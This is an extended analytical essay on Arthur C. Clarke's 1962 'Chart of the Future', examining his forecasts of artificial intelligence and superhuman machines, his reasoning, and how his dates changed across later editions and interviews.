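# Arthur C. Clarke's 1962 Forecast of Artificial Intelligence by About 1990

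## The book, the chart and its entry for artificial intelligence

*Profiles of the Future*, a 1962 collection of essays on technology by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke, ends with a table called the Chart of the Future, in which Clarke gave rough dates for inventions and discoveries up to 2100. Two entries concern thinking machines. One is "Artificial intelligence", which people who cite the forecast usually date to about 1990. The other is machine intelligence overtaking human intelligence, which Clarke placed near 2080. He revised the book in 1973, 1982 and 1999, and people who quote the chart often don't say which edition they used, so its dates should be treated with some care.

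Clarke (1917–2008) taught radar in the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, then took a degree in physics and mathematics at King's College London and twice chaired the British Interplanetary Society, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clarke, Arthur C*. In 1945 he proposed relaying communications around the world through satellites that each stay above a fixed point on the Earth. Most people know him for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film he wrote with Stanley Kubrick.

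### From magazine essays to a book

Accounts of when Clarke began the essays differ by a few years. The Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke* dates the start to 1958. A publisher's blurb on Open Library's catalogue page, *Profiles of the future*, gives 1959 to 1961. In a foreword of April 1999, Clarke remembered a series for *Playboy* that began in 1961; the foreword appears in *Quotes* (2025), a blogger's annotated selection from the 1999 revision, known as the Millennium Edition. He probably remembered the history as simpler than it was. Kirkus Reviews' *Profiles of the Future*, a trade notice of the first edition, names *Holiday*, *Horizon* and *Playboy* as the source of most of the pieces. Harper & Row published the book in New York on June 15, 1962.

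The book's subtitle is *An Inquiry into the Limits of the Possible*, and its opening chapters argue that experts have often been wrong when they declared things impossible. Clarke calls one common error the Failure of Nerve, in which a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see where they lead. His examples come mostly from flight and rocketry. At about the time the Wright brothers were fitting an engine to wings, the astronomer Simon Newcomb published what he took to be a demonstration that no practical flying machine could carry a man any distance. Clarke wanted readers to stop making that mistake about the future, so the essays consider highly speculative possibilities, including invisibility and the fourth dimension.

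The Kirkus reviewer enjoyed the book and admired its crisp explanations of topics such as relativity and time travel. The review called Clarke "the high lama of science fiction and non-fiction" and the essays "way-out entertainments". Its tone is affectionate and not especially solemn, and its readers would have expected entertainment more than forecasts that Clarke could be held to.

*The Shape of the Future*, a 1963 review in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, begins more soberly. The reviewer observes that two or three generations earlier a man could be born and die in essentially the same world, which nobody could now expect. Faster change had made prophecy more hazardous, and the reviewer thought the danger was being too cautious, because most recent predictions looked "unaccountably timid" in retrospect. This was a natural view two years after the first human flight into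 space, and it is close to Clarke's own complaint about experts. It also helps explain why a table running to the year 2100 could seem reasonable to print.

### What stands in the chart

The chart is at the very end of the book. Its entries cover transport, communication, energy, biology and physics, and readers who copy them out arrange them by decade. *Chart of the Future*, a page on the bibliographic site Author Wars, catalogues the chart separately, dates it to 1962, and lists printings that include it, among them the Gollancz hardback at 21 shillings and a Bantam paperback at sixty cents.

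Two such copies are useful here, though both are second-hand. tinerj, a member of the Pilots of America web forum, posted fifteen entries "on the last page" of the book without naming the edition. Manuel Alfonseca gives a fuller list in the blog post *Predictions by Arthur C. Clarke until 2020 (and beyond)* (2022). He does not name the book at all, but he mentions keeping press clippings from 1963, which would tie his list to the first edition or to something Clarke published around the same time. He words several entries differently ("individual radio" for personal radio, for instance), and he publishes the post in Spanish as well as English, so translation may account for some of that. Eleven entries seem to match:

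| Entry | tinerj | Alfonseca |
|---|---|---|
| Translating machines | 1970 | 1970 |
| Planetary landings | 1980 | 1980 |
| Personal radio | 1990 | 1980 |
| Fusion power | 1990 | 1980 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2000 | 2000 |
| Sub-nuclear structure | 2000 | 2000 |
| Interstellar probes | 2020 | 2020 |
| Robots | 2020 | 2020 |
| Bioengineering | 2020 | 2030 |
| Machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080 | 2080 |
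| World brain | 2100 | 2100 |

Neither list defines "artificial intelligence", but the neighbouring entries narrow down what Clarke can have meant by it. He expected machines to translate languages some decades earlier, so in his scheme translation did not require artificial intelligence, or at least was not enough to count as it. Robots come about twenty years after artificial intelligence. Alfonseca describes these as intelligent robots and lists humanoid robots separately, under 1980, which suggests that Clarke saw the body and the mind as separate engineering problems and expected them to be combined last.

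On both lists, the AI entry comes eighty years before the 2080 entry for a machine more intelligent than man, or ninety if the AI entry belongs at 1990. Clarke therefore forecast that machines would surpass people about a lifetime after they began to think. Alfonseca's list has several other advances in between: human hibernation by 2040, the transfer of human memories to a computer by 2050, the remaking of Mars and other planets by 2060, and travel at nearly the speed of light by 2070. Interstellar travel shares the 2080 line, and only the 2100 line comes later, with the world brain, meetings with aliens and the manipulation of stars.

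### 1990 or 2000

Both readers date the AI entry to 2000. Neither gives 1990, the year that usually travels with the forecast.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alfonseca's list goes straight from 1980 to 2000. Anything printed near 1990 had to go under one of those dates. Personal radio and fusion power, which tinerj has at 1990, appear in Alfonseca's list at 1980, and the AI entry could have been moved to 2000. The forum list is better evidence on this point because it has a 1990 heading, with personal radio, fusion power and gravity waves under it, and still puts artificial intelligence at 2000. But its compiler was copying casually. The post dates the book to 1960 and lists robots (2020) before the global library (2010).

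The dates may be reconcilable. Wherever the two lists disagree, they differ by exactly ten years. The science journalist Tim Radford also differs from tinerj by a decade in *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C Clarke review*, for which he seems to have used the Millennium Edition. He gives 2000 as the date by which the global library would arrive, while tinerj gives 2010. Differences of one decade would be expected if Clarke's entries are printed between date lines, because each reader would have to choose the line above or the line below. An AI entry between the lines for 1990 and 2000 would then explain both dates in circulation, and it should be quoted as "during the 1990s".

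This explanation is a guess about the layout. Clarke may instead have moved entries by a decade when he revised the book, in which case the lists differ because they come from different editions. No single way of rounding the dates explains all the differences, since the forum list has the later date for personal radio and fusion power but the earlier one for bioengineering. Radford also had trouble identifying Clarke's revisions in the text. He estimated that as much as 90 per cent of the book dated from 1962, but complained that he could not always tell which passages Clarke had amended, and regretted having thrown away his original copy.

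An early printing would settle the question. Open Library links to an Internet Archive scan of a Bantam paperback. Its page count matches that of the sixty-cent Bantam paperback that Author Wars lists among the printings with the chart. Without the printed page, the only evidence for the year 2000 is two readers' lists, one from an unknown edition and the other probably from a 1963 clipping, while 1990 is just the date customarily given. The 2080 entry is also second-hand, but the two lists agree on it and there is no competing date.

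### "With what, not with when"

Clarke renounces dates in his introduction to the book. "My only concern is with what, not with when," he writes, in the Millennium Edition text that *Quotes* reproduces. For his purposes, it doesn't matter whether a thing takes ten years or ten thousand. He thinks detailed prediction is hopeless because every attempt looks ludicrous within a few years, and he compares his task to surveying the frontiers of an unexplored country whose interior must stay blank until somebody gets there.

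Clarke's essays argue that various things are possible, usually by showing that no law of nature forbids them and that the people who say otherwise have been wrong before. Even a good argument of this kind does not show when something will happen. Clarke's claim that machines can think, for example, would be equally true if they first did so in 1990 or in 2190.

Clarke's renunciation of dates in the introduction cannot cover the chart, because without dates the chart is only a list of topics from the preceding chapters. If he meant it as a bit of fun, as perhaps he did, he should get no credit for the entries that came out well, and neither he nor his admirers were inclined to give that up. He also plainly cared about dates. A page or so before renouncing them, he reviews the predictions in his first novel, *Prelude to Space*, written in 1947. He had put the first rocket to hit the Moon in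 1959, which was exactly right, manned satellites in 1970 and a landing on the Moon in 1978. The last two were each nine years too late, and he cheerfully offers the error as proof of his "innate conservatism".

The chart also conflicts with another warning in the introduction. Clarke tells readers that his chapters will contradict one another because he has followed each possibility to its end as if the others did not exist. Perfect communication and effortless travel, for example, would each leave people little reason to use the other. This is a sensible way to write essays about limits, but a single timeline commits Clarke to all of these things happening in the same world and in a definite order. This problem affects the AI entry more than most. Thinking machines, if they arrived in the 1990s, would presumably change how soon everything below them in the table arrived, yet the later decades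 are evenly spaced, with no sign of such an effect.

Clarke gives one time scale in the introduction, saying that at the present rate of progress he cannot imagine any feat that is possible at all taking more than another hundred years. Counting from 1962 gives a limit of 2062, which excludes the 2080 entry, although counting from 1999 would include it.

Which count applies depends on when Clarke wrote the sentence, and the date of the disclaimer is also uncertain. The compiler of *Quotes* footnotes many departures from the 1962 text but none in these passages. That is weak evidence that they are original, because the compiler also leaves unmarked a remark about the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth's death in 1989. Two other sources suggest that the substance is old. The blurb on Open Library, which seems to belong to the 1973 revision, describes the book as concerned with "ultimate possibilities"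 and not with achievements in the near future. In 1962, Kirkus reported Clarke as saying that the future would be fantastic, which is how the introduction ends. The first readers therefore probably had both the disclaimer and the chart, some two hundred pages apart.

The essays and the chart place thinking machines in different periods. In the 1999 text of the chapter "The Obsolescence of Man", Clarke asks readers to accept, at least for argument's sake, that machines may surpass people in intelligence and versatility "in the very near future". The chart puts that event at 2080, more than a century after the book first appeared.

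## Why Clarke expected machines to think, and what he meant by it

Clarke gives his reasons in "The Obsolescence of Man", chapter 18 of the Millennium Edition. Author Wars' *The Obsolescence of Man* dates the essay to 1961, and a Japanese reader's notes on the book trace it to the July 1961 issue of *Playboy*. *Quotes* reproduces much of the chapter in its 1999 wording. The compiler's notes again miss some later additions, including a remark about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

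Clarke argued that tools shaped the evolution of the apes who used them, and that the computer is a tool of the same importance. He noted that computers already did things that used to need a brain, and he rejected the claim that a machine cannot exceed its makers. He added that electronic parts can be smaller and faster than neurons, and that machines can survive in space where people cannot. He concluded that machines will succeed us. Only the claim about electronic parts comes with a rate of change, so it is the only one that could support a date.

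### Tools and "giant brains"

Clarke begins about a million years ago, with a primate picking up sticks and stones. Using even crude tools favoured an upright walk and skilful hands, and made large canine teeth unnecessary. The tool users' descendants became *Homo sapiens*, and the ape-men died out. Clarke sums this up as "tools invented man". He thinks the cycle is about to repeat, but this time the tools themselves will succeed humans.

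The twist weakens the precedent a good deal. The ape-men were replaced by their own descendants, not by their tools. Their history supports the idea that a technology can transform the species that adopts it, but it is not an example of tools replacing their users.

Clarke calls the idea of a machine takeover a "tired old cliché" and traces it through *Frankenstein* and *Erewhon*. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune*, opened with much the same history. In Clarke's view, the new development was that computers had "breached the barrier between brain and machine". When the first large computers were nicknamed "Giant Brains" in the late 1940s, scientists objected to "brains", but Clarke thought they should have objected to "giant". To him these were dwarf brains, though they could already translate, compose music and play a good game of chess.

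If the barrier is the belief that no mechanism can do what people do by thinking, one real example is enough to overcome it, and Clarke had several. But these examples don't show how many other mental tasks machines would come to do, or how soon. Clarke can't have thought much of the translations, since the chart puts translating machines at 1970.

### Can a machine exceed its makers?

Clarke admits that most computers are "high-speed morons" which do nothing beyond their instructions. His opponents infer that a machine can never be more intelligent than its designers, because a human brain could do anything the machine does, given enough time and patience. Clarke calls this fallacious and adds that it would be no comfort even if true. If a machine works a million times faster than a human, the figure he uses, a person would need about 2,700 years to do one day of its work.

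Clarke relies here on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He quotes Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener rejects the assumption that machines cannot be original, and says they "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His best evidence is a set of checkers-playing machines that went back over past games and adjusted the weight given to features such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it.

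This is a straightforward counterexample, and Clarke was right to reject the general claim. But the example is limited, because the programmers had chosen which features the machine could consider, and it surpassed them at only one game.

In quoting Wiener on machines that transcend their designers, Clarke also replaces the words "may be both effective and dangerous" with an ellipsis. Much of Wiener's article is about that danger. He describes a bottle factory, neither hostile nor clever, that is programmed for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before anyone thinks to stop it. Clarke accepts part of the warning, saying that machines less intelligent than people might escape control through sheer speed. But later in the chapter he dismisses the fear of malevolent machines as absurd, because he thinks greater intelligence brings greater cooperativeness. That may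 answer the comic strips, but it doesn't answer Wiener, whose examples don't depend on malice. Asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, Wiener agreed that there was a danger and blamed "intellectual laziness".

Wiener also does not support Clarke's next claim, that there is "every reason to suppose" machines will become much more intelligent than their builders. He expected the brain to remain better at some level "for a long time at least", even if that level kept rising. Friends of his who worked on chess machines expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make any such prediction himself. Clarke cited Wiener as an authority, but Wiener's views support only the possibility of original machines and, if anything, give reason to doubt that superior ones would come soon.

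### Ten billion neurons

Clarke takes the brain to contain ten billion neurons and treats each as a switch. He recalls that a famous neurophysiologist declared in the 1950s that an electronic model of the brain would be as large as the Empire State Building and would need Niagara Falls to cool it. That calculation assumed vacuum tubes, and the transistor made it obsolete. According to the notes in *Quotes*, Clarke says in the 1962 edition that a computer as complex as the brain would fit on a single floor of the Empire State Building. In the 1999 text, he says it would fit inside a skull. He suggests in both editions that it could eventually be as small as a matchbox.

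The 1999 text also gives the number of components engineers could pack into a cubic foot: up to 100,000 in the 1950s, about a million in the 1960s, and a number "in the hundred millions" by the 1970s. The brain has ten billion neurons in a tenth of a cubic foot, or 100 billion per cubic foot. That is a thousand times the 1970s figure, if that figure is taken as 100 million.

The projections below extend Clarke's series by simple arithmetic on his figures. Clarke does not extend it himself, so the dates are not his.

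| Decade | Tenfold growth per decade, from the 1960s figure | Hundredfold growth per decade, from the 1970s figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1 million | |
| 1970s | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1980s | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 1990s | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2000s | 10 billion | |
| 2010s | 100 billion | |

Machines would reach the density of the brain in the 2010s if density grew tenfold per decade, as it did between the 1950s and the 1960s, but would pass it around 1990 at the hundredfold rate seen between the 1960s and the 1970s.

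Clarke reports the 1970s figure in the past tense, so the sentence must come from a later revision. A measurement from the 1970s cannot be the source of the customary date for the AI entry, which was printed in 1962. The first edition may have given the same number as a projection, which would fit Clarke's next words, "Fantastic though this last figure is". This is a guess, and there is no sign that he ever did the calculation.

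Clarke's calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions about the brain. Modern estimates put about 86 billion neurons in roughly half the space Clarke allows, so the target density is some seventeen times higher and the match comes about twelve years later at the slower rate. A neuron is also more than a switch, since it has thousands of connections to other neurons. If each connection counts as a component, the match takes at least another thirty years at the slower rate.

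A more basic difficulty is that density determines a machine's size, and a machine does not have to fit inside a skull to think. At 100,000 components per cubic foot, ten billion components fill 100,000 cubic feet. That is an office floor of 10,000 square feet with a ten-foot ceiling, which agrees with Clarke's 1962 comparison. By his own figures, somebody with unlimited money could already have assembled as many parts as a brain has neurons.

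Engineers would not have known how to connect the components, or what program to run. Clarke describes the brain's wiring as "circuits of unimaginable complexity", and says nobody expects to understand the brain's full workings in any foreseeable future. If he was right about that, engineers could not hope to copy the brain by the 1990s, however small their components became. A machine that learns might get round the problem, as the checkers-playing machines did in a modest way. But engineers could not work out how to make a machine learn anything else by counting components.

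Clarke's remark that speed can often be traded for size supports the same conclusion. If electronic parts are a million times faster than neurons, ten thousand of them could in principle do the switching of ten billion neurons, although they would still need somewhere to store the state of each one. Clarke says that a good hi-fi set has two or three hundred components, so ten thousand would be enough for about forty sets. Nobody supposed that this many components needed only a little more miniaturisation to think.

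### Space and the succession

Clarke calls space the greatest single stimulus to mechanical intelligence. If the known universe were the size of the Earth, he says, the part where people can live without protection would be about the size of an atom. Machines tolerate extremes of temperature, pressure and gravity, and they can last through journeys of centuries. The first edition also made this part of the argument, but it cited the Prospector and Ranger probes instead of the Voyagers and Pathfinders in the 1999 text.

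Clarke sometimes took a different view. The Space Review quotes him complaining that automatic probes go wrong, usually sooner rather than later, and that in the end "you have to have a man on the job". The article counters that scientists have made great use of robotic spacecraft, which have cost far less than crewed missions, and that the astronauts' repairs to the Hubble telescope were an exception. The chapter has held up better than this complaint on the question of who would do the exploring.

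But a machine can be hardy without being intelligent, and the probes toured the solar system with what Clarke calls "tiny brains". His argument that space travel will lead to great intelligence also needs the premise that harsh surroundings force intelligence upward. His evidence is that whales and porpoises returned to an easy life in the sea and, as far as anyone knows, make little use of their large brains. Natural selection might work like that on animals, but a probe is only as clever as its engineers can make it, and a difficult mission gives them a reason to make it cleverer without showing them how.

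In the last stage Clarke forecasts, machines replace humans. He first expects a brief Golden Age of partnership and perhaps a physical union, in which a person could become "a spaceship or a submarine or a TV network". This passage dates from December 1965 or earlier, because the media theorist Marshall McLuhan quoted it in a newspaper review that month. Kuhns reprints part of the review in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*. Clarke thinks the organic partner will eventually become a hindrance and the machine will discard it, because flesh is a poor engineering material. He describes the eye as a camera made of water and jelly, and says the body spends most of its energy tearing itself down and rebuilding itself every few weeks.

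These are good reasons to think that a machine could outperform a person, but weaker reasons to think that people will disappear, because poorer performers often survive alongside better ones. Horses still exist, for example, even though cars are faster. The reasoning would also be no stronger or weaker if the machines arrived in 2500.

### What "artificial intelligence" meant

None of this explains the date of the AI entry, but it helps clarify what Clarke meant. The phrase "artificial intelligence" was in use by 1962, when Arthur Samuel used it as a title (Samuel, 1962). Open Culture (2026) is therefore mistaken in saying that it "had yet to be used" when Clarke gave a talk in 1964. Samuel worked at IBM and wrote a well-known checkers program, very probably one of those Wiener had in mind. He described artificial intelligence as research into machine methods for problems that "now seem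 to require the exercise of human intelligence", and added that it was no threat to man.

Artificial intelligence in Samuel's sense already existed when Clarke drew up the chart, so he would have had no reason to list it as something to expect decades later. He must have meant an achievement beyond what his "morons" could do.

The 2080 entry covers machines more intelligent than people, so the AI entry has to mean something less. Reading it as a machine equal to a person in every mental respect fits badly with the chapter. If electronic parts already work a million times faster than neurons, a machine that matched human thinking in quality would far exceed it in speed almost at once, and would not need another eighty or ninety years to pull ahead. Either the AI entry refers to something well short of a full human mind or, quite possibly, Clarke did not check the chart against the chapter.

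Clarke's talk for the BBC series *Horizon* is the best evidence from near the time. Thier (2024), in *A British sci-fi writer correctly predicted almost everything about modern living*, identifies the episode as "The Knowledge Explosion", and NDTV's *Elon Musk Reacts To Old Video Of Writer Arthur Clarke* dates the broadcast to September 21, 1964. According to O'Toole's transcript in *Quote Origin* (2026), Clarke called the electronic brains of the day "complete morons" but said "this will not be true in another generation". He continued, "They will start to think, and eventually they will completely outthink their makers."

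A human generation is 25 to 30 years, so one generation after 1964 is 1989 to 1994. That is close to the date usually given for the AI entry, and would also fit an entry in the 1990s. The talk also has the same two stages as the chart, with thinking first and superiority "eventually". Clarke calls the superior machines "remote descendants" of the computers of 1964, which sounds more like 2080 than 2000.

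His wording is looser than the match suggests. He uses "another generation" to date the end of the moron stage, and only the order of the sentences implies that thinking begins at the same time. A machine could stop being a complete moron without thinking in any sense that would impress a sceptic. "Generation" could also mean a generation of computers, which engineers used for a period of only a few years, although a television audience would hardly have understood it that way.

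Clarke was more explicit in a 1978 interview, NOVA's *Sir Arthur C. Clarke's Vision of the Computer-Dominated Future*. He said that the first crude beginnings of artificial intelligence had appeared but that it "doesn't really exist yet at any level", because the most complex computers were still morons. He immediately granted that some of them could learn, so learning was not enough for him, and a program like Samuel's would not have counted. He again treated machines that outpace their creators as a later stage, which would come once systems could keep improving themselves.

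If Clarke meant the same thing in 1962, the AI entry most likely refers to a machine that really thinks, to some degree and about more than one narrow task, but does not yet surpass people. He never specified the degree. An obvious standard would have been the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to credit a machine with thought if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Clarke considered conversation of that kind in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), but the test does not appear in the copies of the chart or in the BBC passage.

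## How Clarke's dates changed in later editions and statements

Clarke revised *Profiles of the Future* three times, but it is unknown whether he ever changed the date for AI. He also gave dates for thinking machines several times outside the book, and those are easier to trace.

### Four charts, few dates

Author Wars has separate pages for *Chart of the Future (Second Edition)* (1973), *Chart of the Future (Third Edition)* (1982) and *Chart of the Future (Millennium Edition)* (1999). These pages list printings, prices and page counts but none of the dates on the charts, so they don't show whether Clarke moved the AI entry. He may have changed some other line, or the cataloguer may have opened a new record for each revised edition.

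| Edition | AI entry | 2080 entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 2000 (customarily 1990) | 2080 | Alfonseca, probably from a 1963 clipping |
| 1973 | unknown | unknown | Author Wars, which gives no dates |
| 1982 | unknown | unknown | Author Wars, which gives no dates |
| 1999 | unknown | unknown | Author Wars, which gives no dates |
| Unnamed edition | 2000 | 2080 | tinerj |

The Author Wars catalogue is also a poor guide to which chart a particular copy contains. It lists the 1984 American hardback from Holt, Rinehart and Winston under the 1962 chart. But according to *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C. Clarke* (2010), a blogger's review of that edition, Clarke had updated the text through 1984, replacing much of the old speculation with fact and adding new speculation to reflect advances in computing.

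A cataloguing mistake seems more likely than Clarke revising the chapters and leaving the chart alone. The 1984 hardback has 255 pages, as do a 1983 Pan paperback that the site lists under the 1982 chart and an £8.95 Gollancz hardback that it lists under the 1973 chart. All three were probably printed from the same typesetting and therefore have the same chart. The Gollancz price also looks too high for 1973, since the Pan paperback listed beside it cost as little as 40p.

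For the 1973 edition, the publisher's blurb promises "corrections and comments where necessary" but does not mention the chart.

The evidence about the 1999 Millennium Edition is better. Radford, who seems to have used that edition for his review, reports that the chart lists translating machines, a key to the languages of whales and dolphins, and efficient storage of electricity by 1970. These could not have been new forecasts in 1999, so Clarke must have reprinted at least part of the old chart, including dates he had already missed. Alfonseca's list also gives 1970 for all three entries.

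Radford dates fusion power ten years later than Alfonseca does, but the two may just have rounded the same entry differently. Popular accounts of the book suggest that Clarke's entries fall between the date lines. They give 2005 for the global library and the mid-1980s for the personal radio, each halfway between the two dates that other readers chose.

The 1999 chart therefore probably still placed artificial intelligence somewhere in the 1990s and superior machines at 2080. But Radford mentions neither entry, so this is a reasonable guess.

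### HAL and the Turing test

Clarke's next date came from the script of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer named HAL runs a spaceship and talks with its crew. HAL becomes operational on January 12, 1992, in the film and in 1997 in Clarke's novel.

Clarke later wrote about HAL's date as though he had believed it, although a date in a story is not normally a forecast and the plot needed a working computer by 2001 whatever he believed. In a postscript to "The Obsolescence of Man", which *Quotes* reproduces from the Millennium Edition, he recalls that "even 1992 seemed a reasonable date" when he and Kubrick were working on the script between 1964 and 1968.

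HAL is a more demanding standard than the AI entry, which Clarke never defined. HAL converses freely, runs a ship and reads lips, so it is at least close to a human mind. If Clarke had a similar machine in mind when he drew up the chart, the AI entry was a bolder forecast than the entries around it would lead a reader to expect. He may equally have become more ambitious after 1962, while working with a film director who wanted a memorable computer.

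In December 1968, eight months after the film opened, Playboy published Clarke's essay "The Mind of the Machine". He gives no year for the first thinking machine, but he discusses how people would recognise one, using the Turing test with a conversation held by teleprinter over some hours.

A program called Doctor had conducted psychiatric interviews, and 60 percent of the patients refused to believe afterwards that they had not been talking to a human psychiatrist. Clarke thought this showed only how little intelligence most conversation takes, because people will talk about themselves indefinitely if somebody says "You don't say!" now and then. He thought a proper test would cover "the whole arena of human affairs", and he judged that engineers were "certainly nowhere near" a machine that could fool many people for much of the time. The machines of 1968 sooner or later gave an irrelevant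 answer that exposed their lack of understanding.

Clarke had no doubt that computers would eventually think. Oliver Selfridge of MIT had said that only a "rabid fringe" believed they already did, and Clarke replied that the fringe would be right in the long run. He also expected a computer to become world chess champion one day, although both programs in the match then under way between California and Moscow were playing badly. He predicted that when a computer did win the title, die-hards would say that chess does not involve real thinking.

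### From decades to months

Clarke's account in the 1968 essay of what follows the first intelligent machine does not fit the chart. He expects "a kind of chain reaction", because intelligent machines will rapidly improve themselves. Within a very few computer generations, each of which might by then last only a few months, "the merely intelligent machine will swiftly give way to the ultraintelligent machine".

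Clarke took the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, one that surpasses people intellectually, from I. J. Good. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. He believed that civilisation's survival might depend on building such a machine, because it could answer our questions and solve our problems. Clarke quotes his remark that the first one "is the last invention that man need make", and comments that the important word is "need". In Clarke's view, most people who ever lived had no choice about what to do, but with such machines their descendants would have to choose.

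Clarke was less comfortable with Good's comparison of building the machine to playing with fire. Good pointed out that fire had helped people keep the other animals at bay, and Clarke answered that this time "we may be the 'other animals'".

He also quoted Marvin Minsky, another MIT scientist, who thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. The chart, however, has a gap of at least eighty years, which is very like a stop. If a computer generation lasts three months and "a very few" means four, the chain reaction takes a year. Four generations would fill the gap only if each lasted at least twenty years.

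They could be reconciled if the AI entry describes something much weaker than the essay's "intelligent" machine. Engineers would then spend most of the 21st century progressing from the first crude thinking to a machine that could pass the Turing test, and the chain reaction would come just before 2080. The dates fit, but Clarke's other remarks in the essay count against this reading. He says that long before the late 21st century, even superior people will be unable to sell their talents. He also says that many people already alive may see a society built on "full unemployment". A baby born in 1968 would be 112 in 2080.

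More likely, he changed his mind. Good published his argument about ultraintelligent machines in 1965, three years after the chart. In the passages of "The Obsolescence of Man" that *Quotes* reproduces, Clarke mentions machines that repair and reproduce themselves, but none that design better versions of themselves. Self-improvement makes the long gap implausible, and he may not have considered it in 1962. If he did reprint the old chart in 1999, he did so without updating it to match his later view.

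In the book, Clarke had thought that machines would probably have to discard their human partners. He now expected superior machines to arrive quickly, but he thought people could live alongside them. *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke* (Fehlinger, 2001) quotes the end of the essay, where Clarke sees no reason why people and machines could not coexist "at least for many centuries". Clarke compares the people of that future to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who live prosperously inside a larger society whose technology they have mostly rejected. He adds that the machines might finally leave for the galaxy and let people run the solar system again.

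Clarke reprinted "The Mind of the Machine" in his 1999 collection *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!*, which caused a small confusion about dates. Slashdot's *Can Androids Feel Pain*, a piece on the new collection, reported that Clarke was predicting the imminent evolution of ultraintelligent machines, which the children of the day would witness. The piece draws on Good, and its title is almost the same as that of a paper by Good that Clarke mentions in the essay. The prediction therefore probably dates from 1968 and should not count as Clarke's view in 1999.

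Clarke finally gave a year for ultraintelligent machines in a talk printed by the California Institute of Technology. The printed talk is undated, but he calls the Early Bird satellite, launched in 1965, five years old, so he was speaking in about 1970. He begins by saying that contact with intelligent aliens or the development of ultraintelligent machines would make any discussion of the future meaningless. He says nobody knows when either will happen, and contact might come tomorrow or in a thousand years, but he adds that the machines will "probably happen by the year 2001".

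This is the same kind of event as the 2080 entry, but Clarke now expected it by 2001, 79 years sooner. The new date fits what he had written in the meantime. If a machine like HAL began work in the 1990s and the chain reaction took a year or two, ultraintelligence would arrive by then.

The remark may not have been a considered forecast. The talk was about life in 2001, so its subject set the date, and Clarke had just said that he was not claiming to predict which of his possible futures would happen. He then spent the rest of the talk on a world without ultraintelligent machines. In that world, a home computer minds and teaches the children and does the tax returns, and specially bred animals, perhaps based on the chimpanzee, solve the shortage of servants. If he meant "probably" literally, he was describing a future he thought unlikely. It seems more natural to read the remark as a quick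 hedge, though it shows how far he had moved from 2080.

### The 2020 forecast and the postscript

Clarke gave no new date for artificial intelligence in his 1978 NOVA interview, but he gave 2020 in a year-by-year chronology of the 21st century. Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* reproduces the entry, "Artificial Intelligence reaches human level", after which the Earth has two intelligent species. *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, a summary on a website devoted to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's writings, describes one species as biological and the other as nonbiological.

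People often date this chronology to 2001 because it appeared in *Reader's Digest* that year, as Open Culture's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts in 2001 What the World Will Look* (2015) explains. It must be a little older, since the Israeli science site Hayadan (2000) had already published an article about Clarke's list of coming breakthroughs. He probably wrote it around 1999, close to the Millennium Edition.

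The chronology is partly a joke. Prince Harry flies in space in 2013, the megawatt-hour replaces the world's currencies in 2016, and Clarke spends his hundredth birthday in an orbiting Hilton hotel in 2017. Its exact years are no more reliable than the chart's decades. But the 2020 entry is more specific than the chart's AI entry, because Clarke says what level the machine reaches.

It is risky to say that Clarke moved artificial intelligence from 1990 to 2020, because the chart's AI entry may not have meant a machine at human level. If it did, he put the date back by twenty or thirty years. If it meant something less, the chart never had a date for human-level intelligence, and 2020 is a forecast of a different event. HAL is a better comparison because it plainly has roughly human abilities. The move from HAL's date of 1992 to 2020 is a delay of 28 years, about as long as the time between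 the film script and 1992. When Clarke gave the 2020 date, he was again expecting the machine in a couple of decades or so.

His dates for superhuman machines instead moved earlier, from 2080 in the chart to 2001 in the Caltech talk. The 2020 entry does not show which of these dates he preferred by the time he wrote it. He reasoned in 1968 that machines would overtake people soon after reaching their level, but a forecast of human-level intelligence does not by itself include that prediction.

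Clarke comes closest to admitting a mistake in the 1999 postscript that recalls HAL's date. He writes that building a computer with anything like HAL's capabilities had "proved far more difficult" than any of the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence imagined, and that some of their predictions "now make embarrassing reading". He includes himself among those who had thought 1992 reasonable, but attributes the embarrassing predictions to the enthusiasts. He does not mention the AI entry. He is more direct about a more flattering error after the chapter on communications, where he says that virtually everything had happened "far sooner than I imagined".

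Clarke also notes that he had thought HAL's lip-reading somewhat improbable, and that researchers were now working intensively on it. Nobody could yet build the general intelligence he had been willing to date to 1992, so he had misjudged which parts of HAL would be hard.

Clarke's postscript is about a machine like HAL. He does not say in it that superior machines will also take longer, and in the chapter just before it he still allows that they may come very soon.

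## Was the forecast wrong? Three verdicts and the evidence

On the most likely reading, Clarke's forecast of AI by about 1990 was twenty or thirty years too early. It can look wrong by decades because no machine of 1990 thought as people do. It can also look roughly right, because by then programs were doing work that had once needed human intelligence. Or it may be impossible to grade, because Clarke never said what observable event would count as the forecast coming true.

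### Possible standards and their dates

An easy standard would be a program that does a specialist's job for a business. From 1980, the Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which components each customer's computer needed. XCON was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. Many companies bought expert systems during the 1980s, and the sellers called them artificial intelligence.

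The entry is unlikely to refer to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, even though that victory falls within the 1990s. Clarke credits much earlier computers in his chapter with playing a good game of chess, so he had no reason to list better chess play as a separate invention.

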